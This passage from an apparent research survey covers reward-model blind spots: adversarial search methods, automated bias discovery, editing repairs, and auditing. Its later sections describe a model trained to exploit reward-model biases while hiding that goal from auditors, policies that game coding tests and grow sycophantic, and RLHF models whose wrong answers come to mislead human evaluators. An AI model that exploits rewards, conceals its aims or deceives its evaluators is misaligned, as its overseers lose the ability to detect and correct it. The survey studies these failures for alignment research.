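The attacks so far look only for responses that score too high. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* by Pathmanathan and Huang, also looks for good responses that score too low. These errors matter too, because a policy will avoid the kinds of answers that the reward model underrates.

REFORM doesn't train an attacker. It steers a language model while the model writes, a technique that researchers call controlled decoding. To find an underrated good response, it works as follows:

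1. A policy trained on the human preferences proposes its five most likely next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the unfinished response with each of the five added.
3. The method favors a token that gives a low reward but is still likely under the policy, adds it to the response and repeats the process.

To find bad responses that a reward model overrates, REFORM uses a policy trained on the same preferences with every label reversed, and favors tokens that give a high reward. It chooses from only five likely tokens, which keeps the text readable. Raising the limit to ten or more exposed more overrated bad responses, but made the text harder to read.

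The reward model learned to score complete responses, so its scores for fragments are only a rough guide. Calculating a fragment's expected score over every possible ending would be impractical.

The printed formula for the first search has a sign error. It chooses the token that minimizes:

r + α · log π

Here π is the token's probability under the policy and α sets the importance of fluency. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so minimizing this sum favors *unlikely* tokens. If two tokens give the same reward and have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, their logarithms are −0.7 and −4.6, and the formula picks the second. The logarithm term should therefore be subtracted when minimizing. The code in the paper's appendix reverses the sign of the reward and adds the token's probability, which favors likely tokens as intended. The printed sign is correct in the search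 for overrated responses, which maximizes the sum.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two datasets about harmful requests, Anthropic's HH and PKU BeaverTails. They began with the 5 percent of training pairs that had the lowest loss, which the reward model ranked correctly with the most confidence. For each pair, they generated a new good response and a new bad one. They counted a new good response as a failure if it scored below the pair's original bad response, and a new bad response if it scored above the original good one.

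The correctly labeled failures were added to the training data, and a new reward model was trained from scratch on the combined set. On HH, this increased the data by a tenth, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, or two new pairs for every pair selected. The total probably includes generated responses that were not failures, because the partial coverage of bad responses makes it unlikely that every generated response was one.

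The search was better at finding underrated good responses than two simpler methods, random rewording and asking a large model to change a named attribute. The simpler methods were about as good at finding overrated bad responses.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the repaired reward models by making responses wordier or by capitalizing, repeating or misspelling harmful words, then measuring how much accuracy fell. The repair improved robustness by 35 to 45 percent on average, although the models became slightly more sensitive to capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on HH and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs, differences this small could be due to chance. Training the existing BeaverTails model further on the new pairs, instead of starting again, reduced its accuracy to about 52 percent, barely better than guessing.

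REFORM relies on the assumption that the preference-trained policy writes good responses and the reversed policy writes bad ones. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this with two AI judges, but people didn't label the new pairs. In one of the paper's examples, the response marked as preferred in the dataset explains how a cyberattack could cause economic panic, and the rejected one is also harmful. A policy trained on such pairs may write a harmful answer. If the reward model correctly gave that answer a low score, REFORM would record the score as an error and train the reward model to reverse that judgment.

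The problem could be worse in a version of the method that needs less compute. This version skips training the two policies and uses the reward model itself to steer a model toward good or bad answers. Any blind spot in the reward model would then also affect which responses count as good.

### ARES

ARES, by Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), varies the prompt as well as the response. A language model called the Safety Mentor builds a harmful request from four parts: a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. It then writes a harmful response and a safe one. If the reward model prefers the harmful response, the search has found an error. A separate AI judge also rates the answer that the policy gives to the same request, which leads to three kinds of failure:

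- The reward model overrates the Mentor's harmful response, but the policy answers safely.
- The policy answers harmfully, but the reward model gives its answer a low score.
- The policy answers harmfully and the reward model gives its answer a high score.

The last is the most serious, because further training would reinforce the harmful answer. The search gives more weight to any topic, persona, goal or tactic that contributes to a failure, so it concentrates on combinations that tend to produce failures, much like a bandit algorithm.

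Liang and colleagues first repair the reward model, using the cases where it scored a harmful response too high, and then train the policy on the repaired model's scores. If they trained the policy first, it would learn from a reward model that still gave high scores to some harmful responses.

The first search exposed a failure in 63.5 percent of attempts. After the repair, a second search did so in 4.3 percent of attempts. These figures include failures of the policy, so they don't show how much the reward model alone improved.

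In a check of 100 responses, three security researchers agreed with all of the judge's "safe" labels and 96 percent of its "unsafe" ones. Liang and colleagues still warn that the judge's blind spots limit what ARES can find. Both searches would miss a harm that neither the judge nor the Mentor detects.

Repair can also make a policy refuse harmless requests. To limit this, Liang and colleagues included examples of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The repaired policy refused 10 percent of harmless test requests with these examples and 19 percent without them.

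### Does retraining remove the blind spot?

The second rounds of Adv-RM and ARES show that retraining fixes more than the examples it includes, because another search with the same method did not quickly find more. But a repeat search tests only the kind of attack that supplied the training examples, and a reward model can learn to resist that kind while remaining open to others.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested this directly on 100 prompts for which all its reward models had ranked the responses correctly. In the first three attacks below, a program edited a bad response step by step until the response outscored the good one or the program reached 512 steps. In the last attack, the program inserted an unrelated sentence into a good response, and the attack succeeded if the score rose.

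| Attack | No special training | Trained against guided token swaps | Trained against inserted sentences | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and moved, repeated or deleted words | 93% | 74% | 85% | 63% |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model's internals | 95% | 68% | 92% | 65% |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by a language model | 99% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

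Training against one attack often gave only modest protection from another. The third row is the most informative because no version of the training included that attack. Combined training raised the average number of steps the attack needed from 49 to 83, but the attack still succeeded 97 percent of the time. Retraining the injury classifier likewise made failures harder to find but did not eliminate them.

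Even so, making overrated responses harder to find may be enough to help, because a policy in ordinary training searches less thoroughly than a program that can test hundreds of variants at every step. In one comparison, an AI judge preferred the response from a policy trained with the combined reward model in 46 percent of cases, preferred the response from a policy trained with the ordinary reward model in 39 percent, and called the rest ties.

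Failures found in one reward model are of limited use for repairing another. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer of attacks involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This fits the finding that reward models with different starting points make different errors. Weak transfer also means an old attack can fail on a retrained model simply because the model is different. A convincing test therefore requires a new search on the retrained model, as in Adv-RM and ARES.

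The repaired reward model also stays fixed while the policy keeps changing. Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually find a way around any single repair. They trained one model to exploit a reward model and a second, the Auditor, to detect exploits from the reward model's internal activity. During later training, the Auditor reduces the reward for any response that looks like an exploit.

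| | Sycophancy | Gaming of coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the exploits found here | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute the weaker result of Adv-RM to biases that both of its reward models learned from the same data. They checked the Auditor's examples of genuine responses against task-specific measures of quality, which helped it. The Auditor is least reliable on exploits it wasn't trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy recognized padding fairly well, and vice versa, but transfer to or from the coding exploits was weak and sometimes little better than chance.

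All these repairs take more compute than ordinary training. Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for the usual procedure. ARES ran for 13 hours on eight processors, and the search took nine of those hours. Generating more attacks of the same kind does not always help. With Adv-RM, adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, probably because the attacks were too similar.

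A collection of failures also doesn't show what the failures have in common, as Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge about REFORM. Without a description of the blind spot, such as "overrates answers that repeat the prompt", a developer can test the repaired model only by attacking it again.

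## Finding and naming a reward model's biases

Attacks such as Adv-RM and REFORM return individual responses that a reward model scores wrongly. For example, an answer about a news event might get a high score even though it includes an invented quotation. The score could come from the quotation, the answer's length, its confident tone or some accident of wording. A developer who knows the cause can state it in a sentence, such as "adding an invented quotation raises the score". The developer can then add invented quotations to other answers, check whether their scores rise, and train the reward model not to reward them. A bias here means a consistent preference for a feature that people don't want rewarded.

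### Biases in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four recent ones and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. To measure length bias, they took a set of school math questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer of about 170 words, and padded the correct answers to about 480 words. Padding should not affect how often a reward model picks the correct answer over the wrong one. The DeBERTa model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

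All five models also had other biases:

| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Add "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average |
| Sycophancy | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise gets right | It favors the user's answer in 24 to 63% of cases |
| Answer order | Move the correct option within a list | Results vary by 2 to 28% |
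| Model style | Compare rewards with how much likelier a response is under one language model than under others | Correlations average about 0.1 and reach 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, in either direction |

Reward models get some of their preferences from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which reward models scored every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". The same developer used the same preference data to build one on Meta's Llama, which favored "Freedom".

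Christian and colleagues tested the ten reward models from the earlier experiment on 54 prompts instead of three, half asking about the best thing and half about the worst. When asked about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The underlying language models' word probabilities show the same difference. When the researchers trained new reward models on identical data, the gap narrowed as the data grew, and closing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. With reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, a gap remained even with that much data.

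Neither answer is an error, since there is no established correct ranking of love and freedom. But the experiment shows that the base model can determine a score when the preference data don't. This may also be why ensembles work better when their reward models are built on different language models.

The policy can introduce a bias too, because preference pairs often consist of its own responses. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", its good answers mentioned "AI" and its poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 41 percent of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1 percent. Human labelers produced a similar imbalance.

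The labels were reasonable because the preferred answers were better, but the labels didn't record why those answers were better. A reward model trained on them favored the version with "AI" in 77 percent of 1,000 new pairs whose content was otherwise similar. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19 to 100 percent.

Hahm and colleagues then used four independent reward models that did not favor the word "AI". Picking the best of several responses still made the word more common, because this policy's better answers contained it. An audit of those four reward models would have found no bias toward the word. The researchers created the link between quality and the word themselves, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. They also tested several ways of making reward models more robust, but these either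 failed to stop the bias from growing or limited how much the policy's answers improved.

### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

Fein and colleagues chose which features to test. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a language model propose them instead. Their target was Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. For each proposed feature A, they measure two quantities:

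- R(A) is the average change in reward when a response has the feature.
- J(A) is the share of pairs in which a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the response with the feature. A tie counts as half.

A feature is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning the reward model favors it but the judge does not.

Comparing ordinary responses would give misleading results, because answers with bulleted lists, for example, may also be longer and more complete. Wang and colleagues use counterfactual rewriting, in which a language model adds the feature to an existing response and changes as little else as possible. The search works as follows:

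1. Six open language models answer prompts on one topic, such as requests for help with Python code, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model compares the answers to each prompt and proposes features that might explain the scores. The search merges similar proposals and starts with 64.
3. Rewriting adds each feature to a sample of responses, which gives R(A) and J(A).
4. The search keeps the features that best combine a high R(A) with a low J(A).
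5. A language model writes four variations of each surviving feature, and the search returns to step 3.

The proposing model isn't told that it is looking for a reward model's biases, because it might then list well-known ones. It is also given reversed scores, so that highly rewarded answers appear bad and it looks for flaws in them.

After five rounds, rewriters from three companies test the remaining features on new prompts, so that the results don't depend on one rewriter's habits. Seventeen features, from 7 of the 20 topics, survived to the end. For 16 of them, an automated check found the feature in at least 91 percent of the rewrites. In a final test on unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

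The oddest discovery began with a typing error in one sampled answer to a political question. The search developed it in four stages:

| Feature | Average change in reward | Judge prefers the response with it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

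The reward model penalized the first two features, so testing only the original proposal would have revealed no bias. Triple spacing also raised rewards on most other conversational topics.

The search also found that, on questions about events that never happened, the reward model favored answers with a brief, uncited quotation from a named official or organization. In one case, the original answer said it could not provide information about a newspaper's corrections, and the rewritten answer added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief called Jane Doe. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was a special case of a broader bias toward specific invented details that are not obviously wrong, and they wrote the broader description themselves. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the answers with them in only 16 percent of pairs.

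The bias toward invented details matters more than the bias toward triple spacing. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.41-point gap from triple spacing corresponds to 60 percent confidence, and the 2.52-point gap from invented details corresponds to 93 percent. Triple spacing therefore produces mostly weak preferences, while invented details can produce confident errors. Training with λ = 1 would multiply the odds of a response by 1.5 for triple spacing and by 12 for invented details. None of the sampled answers originally had triple spaces, so a policy may never learn to use them.

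### Does repeated refinement help?

Wang and colleagues compared their method with a simpler search that proposes many features at once, tests them all and keeps the best. They tested 320 features in each case. Five rounds with four variations per feature did best, three rounds with eight variations came next, and a single round did worst.

Each search's score was the sum of the reward effects of the biases it found, with a discount for any bias that resembled a stronger one. If two biases raise rewards by 2 and 1 and their descriptions have a similarity of 0.9, the score is 2 + 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 2.1. If the similarity is only 0.2, the score is 2.8. Like the coverage score for image classifiers, this score gives little credit for finding the same problem twice.

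The evidence for refinement is suggestive at best, because Wang and colleagues ran each version only once and only six topics produced any biases that passed the checks. Repeating the runs could change the ranking.

The researchers also planted biases to test whether the proposing model would name them. They took an ordinary reward model and raised its scores for one of three features: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headers, or using lists. In a second copy, which served as the judge, they lowered the scores for the same feature, and they added random noise to both. The proposing model often named the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. It did best when only some of the sampled answers had the feature, and worse when nearly all or nearly none did.

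This fits the discovery of triple spacing, which no sampled answer contained and which the search found only through variations. But any language model would propose the planted features, and each setting had only ten trials, so the test gives little evidence about how often the search misses a strange bias.

### Who decides that a preference is wrong?

In this search, Claude first decides which features are undesirable, and Wang and colleagues then remove any they disagree with. They expect the choice of judge to matter little because they think the biases are clearly undesirable to people. They print examples so readers can check.

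Few readers would dispute that triple spaces and invented quotations belong on the list of biases, but other candidates are less clear. One is suggesting that someone who believes in a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. In one example, the original reply to a question about chemtrails is only "I can't help with that", and the rewritten reply adds this suggestion. Some people would find the addition patronizing, and others would find it kinder than a bare refusal. Another candidate is a short checklist for reporting unethical behavior to a platform or the police.

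If the judge is wrong about such a feature, the search reports a false alarm, and trying to repair the reward model would make it worse. A panel of people could settle some of these cases, but the answer may depend on who is on the panel.

A reward model's preferences can also depend on the topic. Skywork-V2-8B favored lists when users asked for instructions for an everyday task, but not across a broad mix of prompts. A list is often the best format for instructions, so a preference for lists can be useful on one topic and a bias on another.

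### Explanations and rubrics

Wang and colleagues' method starts a new search for every topic. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to explain a particular reward model's choices. Given two responses and which one scored higher, the explainer names features that might account for the difference. The method tests each explanation by rewriting both responses, adding the feature to the lower-scored one and removing it from the higher-scored one. The explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

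The explainer then trains on these results, learning to choose explanations that passed instead of plausible ones that failed. On 300 new response pairs scored by one reward model, 48 percent of the explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 32 percent before this training. 36 percent of GPT-4o's explanations passed, as did 21 percent of those from an older method that chooses from a fixed list of features. About half of the trained explainer's explanations were wrong or unconfirmed, so someone using it to audit a reward model would still need to run the rewriting test.

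From explanations of 50 response pairs, He and colleagues derived six candidate biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B:

- padding
- polished, formal wording
- restating the user's own details
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- more forceful wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The last feature is compatible with Fein et al.'s finding that reward models penalize hedging, although the two seem to conflict. A reward model may lower the score for "I'm not entirely sure" but raise it for an invented "80–90% confidence" because the range sounds expert. A precise range is desirable when the evidence supports it, so the description of this feature alone doesn't establish a bias. He et al. used GPT-5.5 to help decide which features to treat as biases, so the definition again depends partly on a language model's opinion.

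They then added these features to rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep rejecting those responses. Its accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing the biases. Knowing them mattered more on a separate test of biases in judges, where accuracy rose from 69.0 to 74.5 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for ordinary data.

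*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGO, a method developed at OpenAI for describing a reward model's preferences as a whole. ARGO searches for a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, that brings a language model judge into agreement with the reward model. A policy writes candidate rubrics, the judge applies each one to many response pairs, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to write rubrics that bring the judge's preferences closest to the reward model's.

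Sodhi and colleagues compared reward models trained on preferences from two groups, one resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and one of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The first group's rubric rewarded accepting the user's premise, a confident tone and concrete results ("highly valued even if minor inaccuracies"). The experts' rubric penalized made-up specifics and false claims to have used a tool. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because the two groups judged different material.

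A rubric can be easier to act on than a list of failures. For a reward model that compares web pages, the rubric gave layout more weight than whether the page worked, and the reward model did prefer a better-looking page with broken buttons. But for the ordinary users' reward model, the best rubrics were about 76 percent accurate, which left roughly a quarter of its choices unexplained. Sodhi and colleagues have not yet tested whether editing a rubric and training on it would change a policy as intended.

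Agreement is also weak evidence because a criterion can predict a reward model's choices just by tending to accompany whatever the model actually uses. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested for this problem in text classifiers. They found ten word patterns associated with particular labels in a dataset, then edited the patterns out of the text to see whether the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the patterns, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on only six. ARGO doesn't include a test like this, so its criteria are best treated as hypotheses to test by rewriting the text.

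### Repair by editing

Once a bias has a name, a developer can sometimes remove it without retraining. The last step in many reward models is a weighted sum:

r = w · h + b

Here h is a list of numbers that represents the response inside the model, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Fein and colleagues collect h for responses with a feature, such as padding, and for matching responses without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

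h′ = h − (p · h)p

Suppose a padded answer has h = (3, 4), a concise version has h = (1, 4), and the weights are (2, 1). With b = 0, the rewards are 10 and 6. If padding corresponds to the direction (1, 0), the edit changes both lists to (0, 4), so both answers receive a reward of 4.

This worked for length, hedging and, in some of the models, answer order. With all three edits combined, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. When the edited reward models chose the best of 64 answers to math questions, the correlation between length and reward almost disappeared, and accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent.

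The edit can also remove useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward model favored high confidence when it could identify the correct answer. The edit raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. With the edit at half strength, the second model kept its original correlation.

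This repair did not work cleanly for sycophancy. Any edit that reduced agreement with users' wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with their correct ones, or had other drawbacks. In terms of the example, the direction for agreeing with the user overlaps with the direction for being right. Fein and colleagues also expect that a single edit won't be enough for model style, which depends on the prompt and is hard to separate from content.

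*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights w instead of h. In a model with a linear last step, the two kinds of edit are closely related. In the example above, changing the weights from (2, 1) to (0, 1) also gives both answers a score of 4. BiasReducer adds a way to choose the edits. It prepares one for each of several listed features, including length, confidence, sycophancy and emoji, and limits each edit's strength so that accuracy on ordinary preference data doesn't fall too far. For a new set of responses, it then picks the features that most affect the scores, without knowing which responses are better.

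Liu and colleagues tested it on five reward models. These are the average accuracies, with guessing at 50 percent:

| Test | Original | Retrained with an existing method | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The largest gain is 18 points on Arena-StyleConflict, which sets style against human preference. This only brings the reward models up to chance, so they no longer favor the wrong answer for its style, but on average they still can't identify the right one.

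The edit also helped in training. A small Qwen policy wrote 274 words per answer at first, 331 after training with the original reward model and 285 after training with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the last version slightly higher for quality and less sycophantic. Fein and colleagues asked whether an edit preserves justified agreement, which an overall sycophancy rating can miss, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. BiasReducer can only target biases on its list, and it could not target triple spacing until someone had found it and added it.

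### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows how many biases a real reward model has, so it is hard to say how many an audit has missed. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this problem by training a language model to exploit a known set of supposed reward-model biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three found it, using methods that included analyzing the model's internal activity and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not find it.

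Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with a public Llama model. The model first learned from synthetic documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for film recommendations or for chocolate in recipes. It then trained on pairs of its own responses, in which the response that exploited more biases was marked as better. The researchers left five biases out of this stage, and the model learned to exploit those as well, which suggests it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it to hide this goal when questioned.

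Questioning then almost never worked, even when the questioner, another language model, knew the secret. Two indirect methods also failed. One had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other had it complete a description of an assistant's strange behavior. In the original study, these methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of samples, respectively.

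Sheshadri and colleagues had more success when they examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into individual features. One feature was active when the model recommended films, wrote needless decimals or urged people to vote, and when it read the documents about the biases. But the researchers already knew what those behaviors had in common. They didn't run a new game, and they are unsure whether the feature would have led an auditor to the answer.

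The game tests an audit of a policy, not of a reward model, and the biases existed only in the documents and in a scoring program. It does separate noticing a model's odd behaviors from explaining what connects them, two tasks that are easy to confuse. The model went on exploiting the biases after it had learned to hide its goal, so an attentive reader could still notice the films and the chocolate, but questioning the model could not reveal why they belonged together.

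### Biases that a search cannot phrase or see

A search like Wang and colleagues' can find a bias only if a language model can put it into words. It could therefore miss a bias involving model style, which Fein and colleagues detected by calculating how probable each response was under ten language models. "More likely under Qwen than under the others" describes one such style exactly, but a model reading a few answers is unlikely to propose that description, and a rewriter has no obvious way to add the style to an answer.

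The rewriting test also rules out features that can't change on their own. Wang and colleagues tell the search to avoid features that would require major changes to a response. It is easy to add a missing clause or remove an extra quotation, but correcting a flawed central assumption in a scientific argument means rewriting everything that depends on it.

The search also depends on the judge detecting the problem. Claude could detect the invented quotations partly because the prompts were about events that never happened. If a plausible false detail in an answer about medieval law led both the judge and the reward model to prefer that answer, J(A) would rise above 0.5 and the search would discard the feature. A stronger shared bias would be even more likely to be discarded.

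A description of a reward model's bias can still help people who cannot judge individual cases. For example, someone who knows nothing about medieval law cannot tell whether a quotation in an answer is genuine. But if rewriting the answer shows that the reward model gives the same bonus to any quotation, that person can see that the bonus does not depend on whether the quotation is genuine.

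## Confident errors of human labelers

A search that treats labelers' judgments as correct can't reveal the mistakes they share with the reward model. To find those, researchers have to check the labelers against another source of truth, such as readers with more time, a program that runs the answer, or a reference answer set in advance.

### Noise and shared misconceptions

Suppose five labelers each pick the better response 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right in 84 percent of cases. With 15 such labelers, it is right in 95 percent. Now suppose the five labelers share a misconception, such as that an answer with citations must be accurate, and it misleads all of them on the same 30 percent of cases. The majority is then right only 70 percent of the time, the same as each labeler alone, and adding more labelers with the same misconception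 does not improve its accuracy.

The independent labelers are unanimous in only 17 percent of cases, and about one in 70 of those unanimous verdicts is wrong. The labelers with the shared misconception are always unanimous, and 30 percent of their verdicts are wrong. A developer who judged the groups by how often their members agree would trust the second group more.

Most real groups fall in between. Suppose each labeler is right 85 percent of the time on ordinary cases but only 10 percent of the time on misleading ones, which make up a fifth of the total. Average accuracy is again 70 percent. A majority vote of five labelers raises accuracy on the ordinary cases from 85 to 97 percent, but lowers it on the misleading ones from 10 to 1 percent.

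Random noise and shared misconceptions also affect a reward model differently. If random noise splits the labels for similar pairs 70 to 30, a Bradley-Terry model fits them best with a reward gap of about 0.85, a weak preference in the right direction. If a shared misconception makes the labels unanimous and wrong, the data put no limit on the gap, so training keeps widening it in the wrong direction and can make the model confidently wrong.

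### Judges misled by a trained model

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used two tasks where they could establish the right answer without relying on the people they were testing.

The first task was QuALITY, which asks questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The correct answer came from three to five earlier readers who had no time limit. The second task was APPS, which consists of programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

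Wen and colleagues used experienced evaluators. For the questions, they hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a trial that removed people who simply agreed with the model. For the programs, they kept 10 of 20 computer science or electronic engineering students. Evaluators had three minutes for each question, with access to the passage, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test inputs. The evaluators judged outputs for 250 problems per task without knowing whether a model had written them before or after reinforcement learning.

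For the questions, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena preferences. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

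| | Questions, task-specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of outputs people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of human judgments that were wrong, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs people approved, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

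People approved more of the outputs after training, although the share of correct outputs hardly rose. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a change in which problems it failed.

In the three settings, 71, 76 and 90 percent of evaluators made more mistakes on the outputs written after training, so the effect was not caused by a few gullible people. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking these outputs as the earlier ones. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote more tests for them.

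The evaluators' written reasons suggest how training changed the model's output. Before training, the model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read, and they often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was 100 percent sure it was correct, but it passed only 27 percent of the tests supplied with the problem.

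Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. The outputs improved, and people approved wrong ones far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the mistaken approvals.

### How sure were the evaluators who were wrong?

Evaluators judged correctness on a five-step scale from certainly wrong to certainly right, with "unsure" in the middle. On the questions, training increased the number of wrong answers that people marked as correct with 100 percent confidence. On the programs, the increase was mainly in wrong programs marked as correct with 75 percent confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to call any program free of bugs when they know how hard programming is.

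The paper calls these results preliminary and warns against reading the confidence figures as probabilities, because the pay distorted them. For programs, a judgment made at 100 percent confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, a judgment at 75 percent earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. Claiming certainty had the highest expected pay however unsure the evaluator was. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming 75 percent and $2 for answering "unsure". For questions, the pay depended only on whether the judgment was right, so evaluators had no financial reason to report their confidence accurately.

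The change over training is more informative than the levels because the pay was the same for outputs from before and after, so people had the same reason to exaggerate their certainty both times. Yet on the questions, they were certain about more wrong answers after training.

### Was the training realistic?

One objection is that the evaluators had too little time. A passage of 5,000 tokens has well over 3,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument and what they could find by skimming. Wen and colleagues chose the time limits to resemble ordinary labeling, where people often spend about a minute on a comparison. The experiment therefore shows what hurried labelers miss, and careful ones might do better. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters each, and far weaker than current ones. A stronger model would get more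 of these questions right, but its remaining mistakes could be harder to catch.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to extend the experiment, and noticed that their retrained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98 percent of its answers. The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the policy, and GPT-4o judged that the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. The reward model was not given the story at all. The policy therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognize one, so it could reward little besides a persuasive argument.

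Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. This time they gave both models the full story, using a newer Llama model that could fit it. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they kept the new model but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But on the forum LessWrong, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. The original team replied there that many companies also shorten inputs during training, and that withholding the story imitates people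 who have no time to check it. The original team stands by its claim that the deception was unintended.

The critique greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary training produces misleading models, but it matters less for what the experiment shows about people. The evaluators had the whole passage and still approved 65 to 70 percent of the wrong answers, and a bug in the policy's training does not make those judgments correct. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general danger, and note that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behavior in deployed systems.

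### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more time and internet access solve the problem, with participants who had around 20 minutes per question. The study looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes.

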